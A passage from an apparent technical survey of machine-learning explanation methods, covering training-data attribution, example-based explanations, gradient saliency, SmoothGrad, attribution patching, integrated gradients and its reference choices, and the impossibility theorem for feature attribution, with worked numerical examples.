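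BM25 was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, and TrackStar at finding ones that raised the probability of the answer. Many of the influential texts did not state the fact. Some supported the answer by making a type of relation, a common entity or a name more likely in general. The gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text. The extra training step measures how a sentence would change the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training.

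Success on a small set of candidates is also poor evidence that a method can search a training corpus. TRAK, an earlier influence method, scored 0.401 when it had to find the right sentence among about 300 distractors, but 0.001 when Chang and colleagues ran it on all 19.6 million sentences. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact.

Later work has not settled which approach is better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others, and that simple similarity matches influence functions on text classification. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tested its own method by retraining without the 20 to 100 training samples the method selected. This raised the loss more than removing samples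 selected by BM25, a text-embedding model or TrackStar. Retraining is the right kind of test, but the results cover only four test samples.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, to check that the models learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked texts were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly reports that standard influence functions often return text that resembles the query only in its syntax. Choosing examples by influence score therefore doesn't guarantee more meaningful ones than a similarity search would return.

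Most of these comparisons use word overlap or a separate embedding model for retrieval. They show that similar text and influential text can differ, but they are weaker evidence about neighbours in a language model's own embedding.

### The case for examples

Real examples have advantages that a better influence estimate would not provide. Poché and colleagues point out that they are plausible by definition and don't require trust in a second, generative model. An expert can also judge them without knowing how the model works. The 14 doctors and medical students who tried the heartbeat system compared the neighbours' traces in clinical terms, such as whether a particular wave was present. They accepted wrong predictions less often with the neighbours than with LIME's highlights.

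The examples also revealed a problem in the data. Some nearly identical heartbeats had different labels, because the people who labelled them had also seen the beats before and after, which the network never received. Several participants noticed this and asked how the labels were assigned, which a list of feature weights would have given them no reason to do.

The neighbours were least helpful for rare conditions. One abnormal type made up 2.7% of the training data, and the network classified it correctly 70.5% of the time. The neighbours shown for this type often looked wrong to the participants, who did not realise that the network had seen few similar cases. Showing the number of training examples in each class would have helped them realise this.

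The nearest examples also don't show which similarity the model used. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round, where a person assumes the model matched them by colour when it actually used shape. The heartbeat system includes an editor, so a doctor who suspects that the network is reacting to a beat's narrowness can stretch the beat and see whether the neighbours change.

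A bank would also face a privacy problem, because its examples are other customers. Dodge warns that a record without a name can still identify someone through a combination of details such as birth date, gender and location. The bank therefore often can't show the applicant the details she would need to judge whether a past customer is comparable to her.

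## What an input gradient leaves out

Input gradients avoid the privacy problem of showing other customers' records, and they have none of LIME's sampling noise. One backward pass through a network gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to every input. If the result misleads someone, the cause is what a derivative measures or which output the developer differentiated.

### The gradient and gradient × input

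Saliency maps rest on the first-order Taylor approximation

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + Σ hᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ,

where h is a small change to the input. The derivatives show how the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel. People usually want to know something else, namely which pixels led to the score. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* puts it, feature attribution often measures local sensitivity and not the effect of a change that matters to a person.

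Gradient × input applies the same approximation to a large change. Setting h = −x replaces the input with zeros, which gives f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Each term in the sum is one feature's attribution. The sum equals f(x) exactly for a ReLU network without biases, but it can be far off for networks with biases or other activation functions.

Multiplying by the input also means that a feature with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, gradient × input can never highlight the ball. Changing only the numbers that represent the pixels can therefore change the map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave the same outputs for the same handwritten digits, one with pixel values from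 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient × input produced different maps.

When drawing gradient maps for photographs, Smilkov and colleagues plot absolute values because the maps look clearer, but this hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

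### Saturation

Take the model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, its output rises from 0 to 0.993. The derivative is 5e^(−5x), which has fallen to 0.034 by x = 1. Gradient × input is also 0.034 there, so it accounts for about 3% of the rise. The derivative correctly shows that a little more x would add almost nothing, yet x is the only input and produced the whole output. (Integrated gradients, with 0 as the reference input, gives the full 0.993.)

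Saturation can shrink a gradient without changing the ranking of features. Suppose a credit model adds up the evidence into a total z and converts it to a probability p with the logistic function. Each feature's derivative is then p(1 − p) times its effect on z. This factor is 0.24 for an applicant with p = 0.42 and 0.001 for one with p = 0.999. The second applicant's derivatives are about 240 times smaller, but their ranking is unchanged because every feature is multiplied by the same factor.

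When one feature saturates and another does not, the gradient can rank them in a different order from their contributions to the output. Suppose z = (1 − e^(−5t)) + 0.1·m, where t is job tenure and m is income, both scaled to equal 1 for this applicant. Tenure adds 0.993 to z and income adds 0.1. The derivative is 0.034 for tenure and 0.1 for income, so both the gradient and gradient × input rank income first.

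### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of deep networks often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues examined one possible reason by adding noise to a photograph in steps too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. A network of ReLU units is made of many linear pieces, and the gradient jumps wherever two pieces meet. Researchers often call such gradients "shattered".

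The output of f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 5cos(500x), swings between −4 and 6. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) uses a similar ripple to show that two models with almost the same loss everywhere can have very different gradients.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

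SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

In the ripple example, adding noise with σ = 0.01 to the input brings the expected derivative to 1.00, but an average of 50 samples still has a standard error of about 0.5. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and report little visible change beyond 50 samples.

The SmoothGrad paper judges its maps by eye, mainly by whether the highlights fall on the object, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. It acknowledges that the speckles might be faithful, if the network depends on scattered pixels, and that averaging might sharpen the maps for some other reason.

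The averaging also makes the explanation less local. In the earlier cubic example, SmoothGrad's attribution changes sign as σ grows. The usual noise settings change the input substantially, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the attributions "slightly less precise". If a photograph's root-mean-square brightness is half the maximum, noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range moves it 30% as far in pixel space as replacing it with black would, though in a random direction.

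Some noisy pixels also fall outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the proportion of noise from this source as high as 12.6%. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since 15% noise pushes about 12% of pixels out of bounds if their values are spread evenly over the range. The proportion does not measure how much those pixels distort the map.

SmoothGrad does little about saturation. For 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 raises the average derivative only from 0.034 to 0.045.

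### Stability on nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much explanations change between similar inputs. If e(x) is the list of attributions for x, their measure is

L(x) = the maximum of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ close to x.

An optimiser searched for the worst x′ using up to 200 explanations per input, or up to 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search can miss the true maximum, so its result is a lower bound.

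For a plain signed gradient, L also limits the error of the linear approximation. If L is the true maximum, the approximation is off by at most ½L‖h‖² for any change h within the neighbourhood. A small L therefore guarantees that the gradient predicts the effect of nearby changes well.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME and SHAP with saliency maps, gradient × input, integrated gradients and other methods on a network that classified handwritten digits. Tiny changes to a digit significantly changed the explanations from every method, and LIME's most of all. In a separate test with random noise, the predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed greatly. They concluded that methods that query the model on perturbed inputs are generally less stable than gradient methods.

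Gradients were not stable either. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost indistinguishable version with a very different saliency map. The network's probability for the breed was 0.7308 on one image and 0.7307 on the other.

The comparison between methods is less certain than the finding that all of their explanations can change between nearby inputs. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies L by ten, so L is comparable only between methods that use the same scale. LIME's random sampling also raises its L. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.02, two inputs 0.001 apart can produce a ratio of 20 even when the model treats them identically. The smaller search budget probably lowered LIME's L, because a shorter search can miss higher values.

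*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal et al., 2021) links SmoothGrad to C-LIME and bounds L for both methods by G/(2σ), where G is the largest gradient of f. This bound seems too small when slopes change sign. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, so the bound is 0.5/σ, but SmoothGrad changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero. A bound of G/σ does hold, so more noise still guarantees more stability. With enough noise, though, the map hardly depends on the input, so it is stable but useless as a local explanation.

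### Which output to differentiate

A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂, … to probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σ exp(fⱼ). Developers often differentiate the logit rather than the probability, because p flattens near 1. Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit for problems with several classes.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds ∇g to each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because exp(g) cancels in the softmax. Suppose a bank's network has a "repays" logit of 0.5·I − 0.4·D − 1.34 and a "defaults" logit of 0, where I is income and D is debt, both in tens of thousands of euros. An applicant with I = 3 and D = 1.2 gets a repayment probability of 0.42. Adding 0.4·D + 0.9·A to both logits, where A is age in decades, leaves every applicant's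 probability the same, but the gradient of the "repays" logit is now largest for age and zero for debt.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a large image network, that gave the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps made from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the photographs, but those made from its probabilities did not change.

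The gradient of log pᵢ is also unaffected by such a shift, because it equals ∇fᵢ − Σ pⱼ∇fⱼ and any shared term cancels. But it shrinks towards zero as pᵢ approaches 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate it. Differentiating the log-odds, log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), avoids both problems, because the log-odds depend only on the probabilities and do not flatten near pᵢ = 1.

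Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet those of ordinary networks often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also act as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. If all classes are equally common, one can read the logit fᵢ(x) as the logarithm of the probability density of image x within class i, plus a constant. The gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of class i, and these may not involve the features that distinguish that class from others.

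To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Score matching" trains the implicit model to resemble the real images, and "anti-score-matching" does the opposite. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
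|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |

They then used each network's gradients to choose the least relevant pixels, erased those pixels, and measured the accuracy of the standard network. Gradients from the score-matched network and the one with a gradient penalty identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a pixel-removal test even if it comes from a different model than the one being tested.

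The cause remains uncertain. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images even though it did not train the implicit model directly. Smoother gradients might explain both the better maps and the better images.

### Highlighting features of other images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are the ones that help with classification. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, kept only the top k%, and trained a new network on the result. They did the same with the bottom k% and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means pixels with large gradients carry more useful information than pixels with small gradients.

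The difference was positive for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, but for one trained on pictures of clothing it was mostly no better than with a random ranking. For deep ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

This test assumes that the new network learns the same features as the original, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, but their gradients highlighted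 both blocks.

When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This supports their explanation that the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their useful features, which they call feature leakage. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and occlusion showed the same leakage.

A simpler dataset shows why. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its derivative with respect to each of them is 1. Shah and colleagues found that an ordinary network with one hidden layer also gave these five positions equal gradients. They proved that this happens for at least one best-separating classifier of infinite width. Gradient × input would pick out the right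 position here because the others are zero, but it loses this advantage when the irrelevant block contains a bright pattern.

The leaked gradient is a correct derivative. The network has to detect digits in both places, so drawing part of a digit over the pattern could change the score. The map misleads only readers who take it to show where the evidence lies in this particular image.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes, largely removed the leakage and made the differences in the retraining test positive, but the resulting robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images. Their cleaner maps also explain only the robust networks, not the standard one a company may have deployed.

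### Curvature in language models

A language model receives each token, a word or part of a word, as an embedding. Removing or replacing a token can move this vector a long way, so a derivative may predict the effect badly. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write the error of the linear approximation as

½·hᵀH(ξ)h,

where h is the change to the embeddings and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the next token's log-probability. The point ξ lies somewhere between the old and the new embeddings. If H stays roughly constant, doubling the change quadruples the error. If the gradient is zero, this term accounts for the entire effect.

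Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function log(1 + e^z), which is almost flat when z is very negative. At z = −6 the derivative is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the function's rise from there to z = 2 is 0.02. The actual rise is 2.12.

HETA adds a sensitivity score based on H at the input itself. This helps at a peak or valley, where the slope is zero but the curvature is not. It helps much less in a flat region, where both are close to zero. At z = −6, including the second derivative raises the estimate from 0.02 to only 0.10. For 1 − e^(−5x), it raises the estimate from 0.034 to 0.118, still far below 0.993. HETA also masks each token and measures how the prediction changes, which works in flat regions because it does not use a derivative.

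### Estimating the effect of swapped activations

Activation patching tests which internal parts of a model matter for an output. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in, and replaces a single activation with its value from a prompt about Beijing. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the activation mattered. But every test needs another run, and the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

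Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ as (a′ − a)·∂L/∂a, where L is the loss. This is gradient × input applied inside the network, with the second prompt's activation as the baseline instead of zero. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all activations.

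A gradient estimate can miss important activations when attention is saturated. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the model computes them with a softmax over products of "query" and "key" vectors. If only one key changes, its weight is a logistic function of its product with the query plus a constant. If the input to that function falls from 8 to −2, the weight drops from nearly 1.00 to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but extrapolating from the gradient at 8 gives a change of only −0.003.

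Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the city prompts with Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the correction removed many of the misses.

Gradient estimates can also miss an activation's effect when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01. To reduce such misses, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

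This recovered three neurons whose effects the basic method had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have failed for another reason, perhaps because several indirect effects cancelled.

Despite these misses, attribution patching found the most important activations with less computation than any other approximation in the comparison. It works well as a filter because researchers can then patch the highest-ranked activations and discard the false positives. Patching only those activations would not reveal any that the method missed, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining activations to estimate an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. They tested few prompt pairs, and the method was somewhat less effective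 on two unrelated passages of text than on closely matched prompts.

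## How the reference input changes integrated gradients

A derivative at x misses any effect that has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the derivatives along a straight line that starts at a reference input x′, such as a black image, and ends at x. (Many papers call x′ the baseline.) The attribution of feature i is

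IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness. Completeness repairs saturation, because the attributions have to account for the full rise in the output. In the earlier example with tenure and income, tenure now gets 0.993 and income 0.1, so tenure ranks first.

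Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness needs stronger conditions than the original paper stated. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) do not exist where x₁ = x₂, which is true all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the developer writes the function. If the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, then x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0 and 1, while the equivalent x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives them 1 and 0. Such ties can arise where a network takes the maximum over neighbouring pixels of the same colour.

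### One input, four references

Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The output is 0 at each of these references:

| Reference | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With the reference (0, 0), both features equal α along the line. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂ = α, which averages 0.5, and x₁ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. With the reference (1, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0. With the reference (2, 0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1 along the line, so its attribution is negative even though raising x₁ would raise the output.

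All four rows satisfy completeness. The model's output is also near zero for all four references, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so neither criterion can be used to choose between them.

Changing the reference can flip an attribution's sign even when the model is linear. In the earlier linear example, the applicant's €12,000 of debt had an attribution of −0.24 against a reference with no debt. Against a reference with €15,000 of debt, the attribution is +0.06, because she owes less than the reference amount.

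Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution inherently depends on a reference, because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without that cause. This is a good argument for having a reference, but it leaves the developer to decide what "without" means. A loan applicant with no income, no debt and an age of zero, for example, isn't a neutral reference. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that if the reference for blood sugar is 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 for a patient whose level is 0, although that level would be fatal.

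A developer might use the average person as the reference, or use many real people as references and average the attributions. The two methods can give different attributions. In the product example, averaging the attributions over the references (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives 0.5 for each feature. Using the average of those references, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.375 for each feature. These add up to 0.75 rather than 1 because the output at that reference is 0.25.

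### What a missing pixel looks like

Integrated gradients with a black reference gives black pixels no credit, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero for them. Gradient × input likewise gives the black ball's pixels no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients with a black reference to Inception V4, an image classifier, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. A reference of any other single colour gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

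Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the reference input because it contains no objects. They warn that a low score alone doesn't make an image a suitable reference. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and the microscope would then leave traces in the explanation. An image of random noise also contains no objects. They suggest that black may give cleaner edges than noise, but that concerns how plausible the explanation looks to people.

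Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives:

| Reference | How to make it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel as far as possible from its value | Still contains much information about the image |
| Blurred | Blur the image | Gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random | Some pixels land close to their real value by chance |
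| Gaussian noise | Add noise to the image | Some pixels land close to their real value by chance |
| Training images | Draw real images at random | Needs more samples to settle down |

Averaging the attributions over many random references makes the result depend less on which ones were drawn. When the references are training images, this average is called expected gradients. Unlike a single black reference, it can give importance to black pixels, because most training images have another colour in the same place. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

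Sturmfels and colleagues compared the references on 1,000 correctly classified images. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average value or a blurred version and measured how far the score fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test itself blurred the pixels, so the ranking of references depends partly on whether the test and the explanation use the same definition of "missing". When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of each map's highlights, all the references did about equally well and only slightly better than random. Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best reference.

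### Adding a constant to every input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* treats the dependence on the reference as a defect. It compares two digit classifiers, one with input pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels coded from −1 to 0. The networks differ only in their first-layer biases, which cancel the shift in the inputs. Integrated gradients produced different maps for the two networks when the reference was all zeros, but the same maps when it was black, which the paper defines as the lowest pixel value in the dataset.

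The zero reference input is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. The two maps therefore compare the same digit with different images, so there is no reason for them to agree.

The paper's second test added a picture of checkered boxes to every image and again corrected the biases. This time the black reference failed too, and the boxes appeared in the heatmap, because an empty image in the new coding is no longer uniform but consists of the checkered boxes. If the developer adds the same picture m to the reference, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′ and the gradients along the path are unchanged, so the attributions are identical. The paper tested only the zero and black references.

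This answers the claim that integrated gradients is inherently unreliable under such shifts, but the attributions can still mislead in practice. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.005 to the score per year of age. For a 24-year-old, a zero reference gives age an attribution of 0.12. If a colleague recodes the column as years above 18 and adjusts the bias term to match, zero now means age 18, and the attribution falls to 0.03 while every prediction stays the same. Many developers also standardise their columns, which makes zero the average. Stating the reference in the original units, as "compared with an 18-year-old", makes the change visible.

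### What a missing word looks like

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the reference input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents no importance, though they acknowledge that it is not a valid input. The method was still useful for debugging a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. It showed that the network associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions. However, the points between zero and the embedding of "charles" aren't words either, so part of each attribution comes from inputs unlike any in the training data.

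A mask token makes a better reference if the model was trained on masked text. Steerling-8B, the language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, was trained to reconstruct texts with a random share of the tokens masked, from none to all. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and replacing whole tokens with it keeps the input in distribution. But the straight path of integrated gradients would still pass through mixtures of a token and the mask, which do not occur in training. A model trained only to predict the next token has no such mask.

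The reference can also be another real sentence, such as the Beijing prompt in attribution patching. The explanation is then about why the model answered "Spain" for Barcelona but would have answered differently for Beijing.

### Other paths

The attributions depend on the path as well as its starting point. In the product example, suppose the path starts at (0, 0) and x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes. The output stays at 0 while x₁ rises because x₂ is 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1. Changing x₂ first swaps these attributions, and the straight line gives each input 0.5.

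Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the reference, they should get equal attributions. The original paper claims that only the straight path guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four corrected versions. Each shows that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class to satisfy a particular set of conditions. The proofs don't show that an attribution method must satisfy those conditions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value. Changing the features one at a time and averaging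 over both orders gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that adapts to the model and changes the least important pixels first. For a photograph of a flower pot, its map had less noise outside the pot than the map from the straight path. That makes the map look more plausible, but a network might use the background. Sarpong and Commey list other paths, including some through blurred versions of the image and some defined by a generative model. They recommend that researchers report the path along with the reference.

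### Too few steps

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Their formula takes the gradient at the end of each step. For 1 − e^(−5x) between 0 and 1, where the exact attribution is 0.993, taking it in the middle is far more accurate for the same computation:

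| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 0.993 |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends checking that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the reference, and using more steps to approximate the integral if they don't. This check can miss errors that cancel. Suppose f = e^(−5x₂) − e^(−5x₁), with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output is 0 at both points. The exact attributions are 0.993 and −0.993, but a single step that uses the gradient at the input gives 0.034 and −0.034, which also add up to 0. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the attributions feature by feature would reveal the error.

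### The impossibility theorem

The applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the model, the sign of the income attribution can be worthless for answering this question, although many people would rely on it.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which now allows for a distribution of references, means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the references. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties (given the conditions on derivatives), and so does SHAP. For a model that is such a sum, the two properties together make the attribution of feature j equal to fⱼ(xⱼ)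 minus the average of fⱼ over the references.

The theorem also requires a flexible class of models. For any behaviour near x that the user wants to test for, the class must contain the functions that behave that way near x and consist of a few straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks meet this requirement when the behaviour is made of straight pieces. Finally, the feature must be continuous near x, and some of the references must lie outside the interval the user is asking about.

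Two credit models show why the theorem holds. Only income affects the score, the applicant earns €30,000, and the reference earns €10,000. The scores follow straight lines between these points:

| Income | Score, model U | Score, model D |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 (reference) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| €25,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| €30,000 (applicant) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| €35,000 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Income has an attribution of 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12 in both models, but near the applicant, a higher income raises the score in model U and lowers it in model D. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any local behaviour and any number, the class contains a model with that behaviour and that number as its attribution. They build this model by adjusting the slope outside the interval until the output at the references has the required value.

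Suppose the applicant decides between "rising" and "falling" from the attribution alone, possibly with the help of a coin toss. If she answers "rising" with probability q when she sees 0.12, she is right with probability q under model U and 1 − q under model D. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the explanation. The paper defines specificity and sensitivity as the probability of a correct answer for the worst model of each type, so their sum is at most 1.

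"No better than guessing" is therefore a statement about guarantees. It doesn't mean that the sign is wrong for half of the models that banks train. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and this limits what anyone can infer from their results. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That description is closer to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which argues that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can rank the features differently.

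Bilodeau and colleagues also consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of these models. They state this result for references over which xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, but their proof also requires x to average zero. For n = 2, a single reference at 0.8 meets the stated condition, yet the signs differ in only about 2% of models, because integrated gradients behaves much like the gradient when the reference is this close to the input.

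To test whether the problem arises in trained networks, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher after an increase than after a decrease, and whether it changed much. They then tried to predict both results from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, those from the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better. For integrated gradients, using each feature's minimum as the reference generally worked better than using its mean, but predictions with either reference were often close to guessing.

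For images, every method performed about as well as guessing. This result is weaker evidence about how people use saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually look at whole regions.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is simple enough. For a linear model, every method in the experiments recovers the direction. The gradient also distinguishes models U and D, with slopes of +0.01 and −0.01 per €1,000, because it ignores what happens at €10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the gradient can perfectly detect whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output. In their proof, they choose "small enough" separately for each model. A single distance works for a whole class of models only if how sharply they curve is limited.

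A developer who can query the model can answer the applicant's question directly, because the scores at €29,000 and €31,000 are enough to distinguish models U and D. For harder questions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries work if the model's slope has a known limit. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changes of 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method would be impractical for a whole photograph.

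Integrated gradients can also answer the applicant's question if the reference lies inside the interval she cares about. With a reference income of €29,000, the method attributes +0.01 to her income under model U and −0.01 under model D.

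## Saliency maps that do not depend on what the model learned

Integrated gradients averages true derivatives of the model. Some other methods change the derivative as it passes back through the network, which gives much sharper pictures. The best known of these is guided backpropagation, which can outline a cat very cleanly. The outline may look almost the same when a user asks about a different class, or when random numbers replace the weights of the later layers, so it doesn't show that the network recognised the cat.

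### Rules that alter the gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, from the output back to the pixels. At a ReLU unit, the true gradient passes through if the unit's input was positive and stops if it was negative. DeconvNet, an older method, ignores the unit's input and blocks negative gradients instead. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

| Input to the unit | Gradient from the layer above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
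|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, a stronger response from the unit would lower the class score. Guided backpropagation discards such negative gradients at every layer, so its map is not the derivative of the class score.

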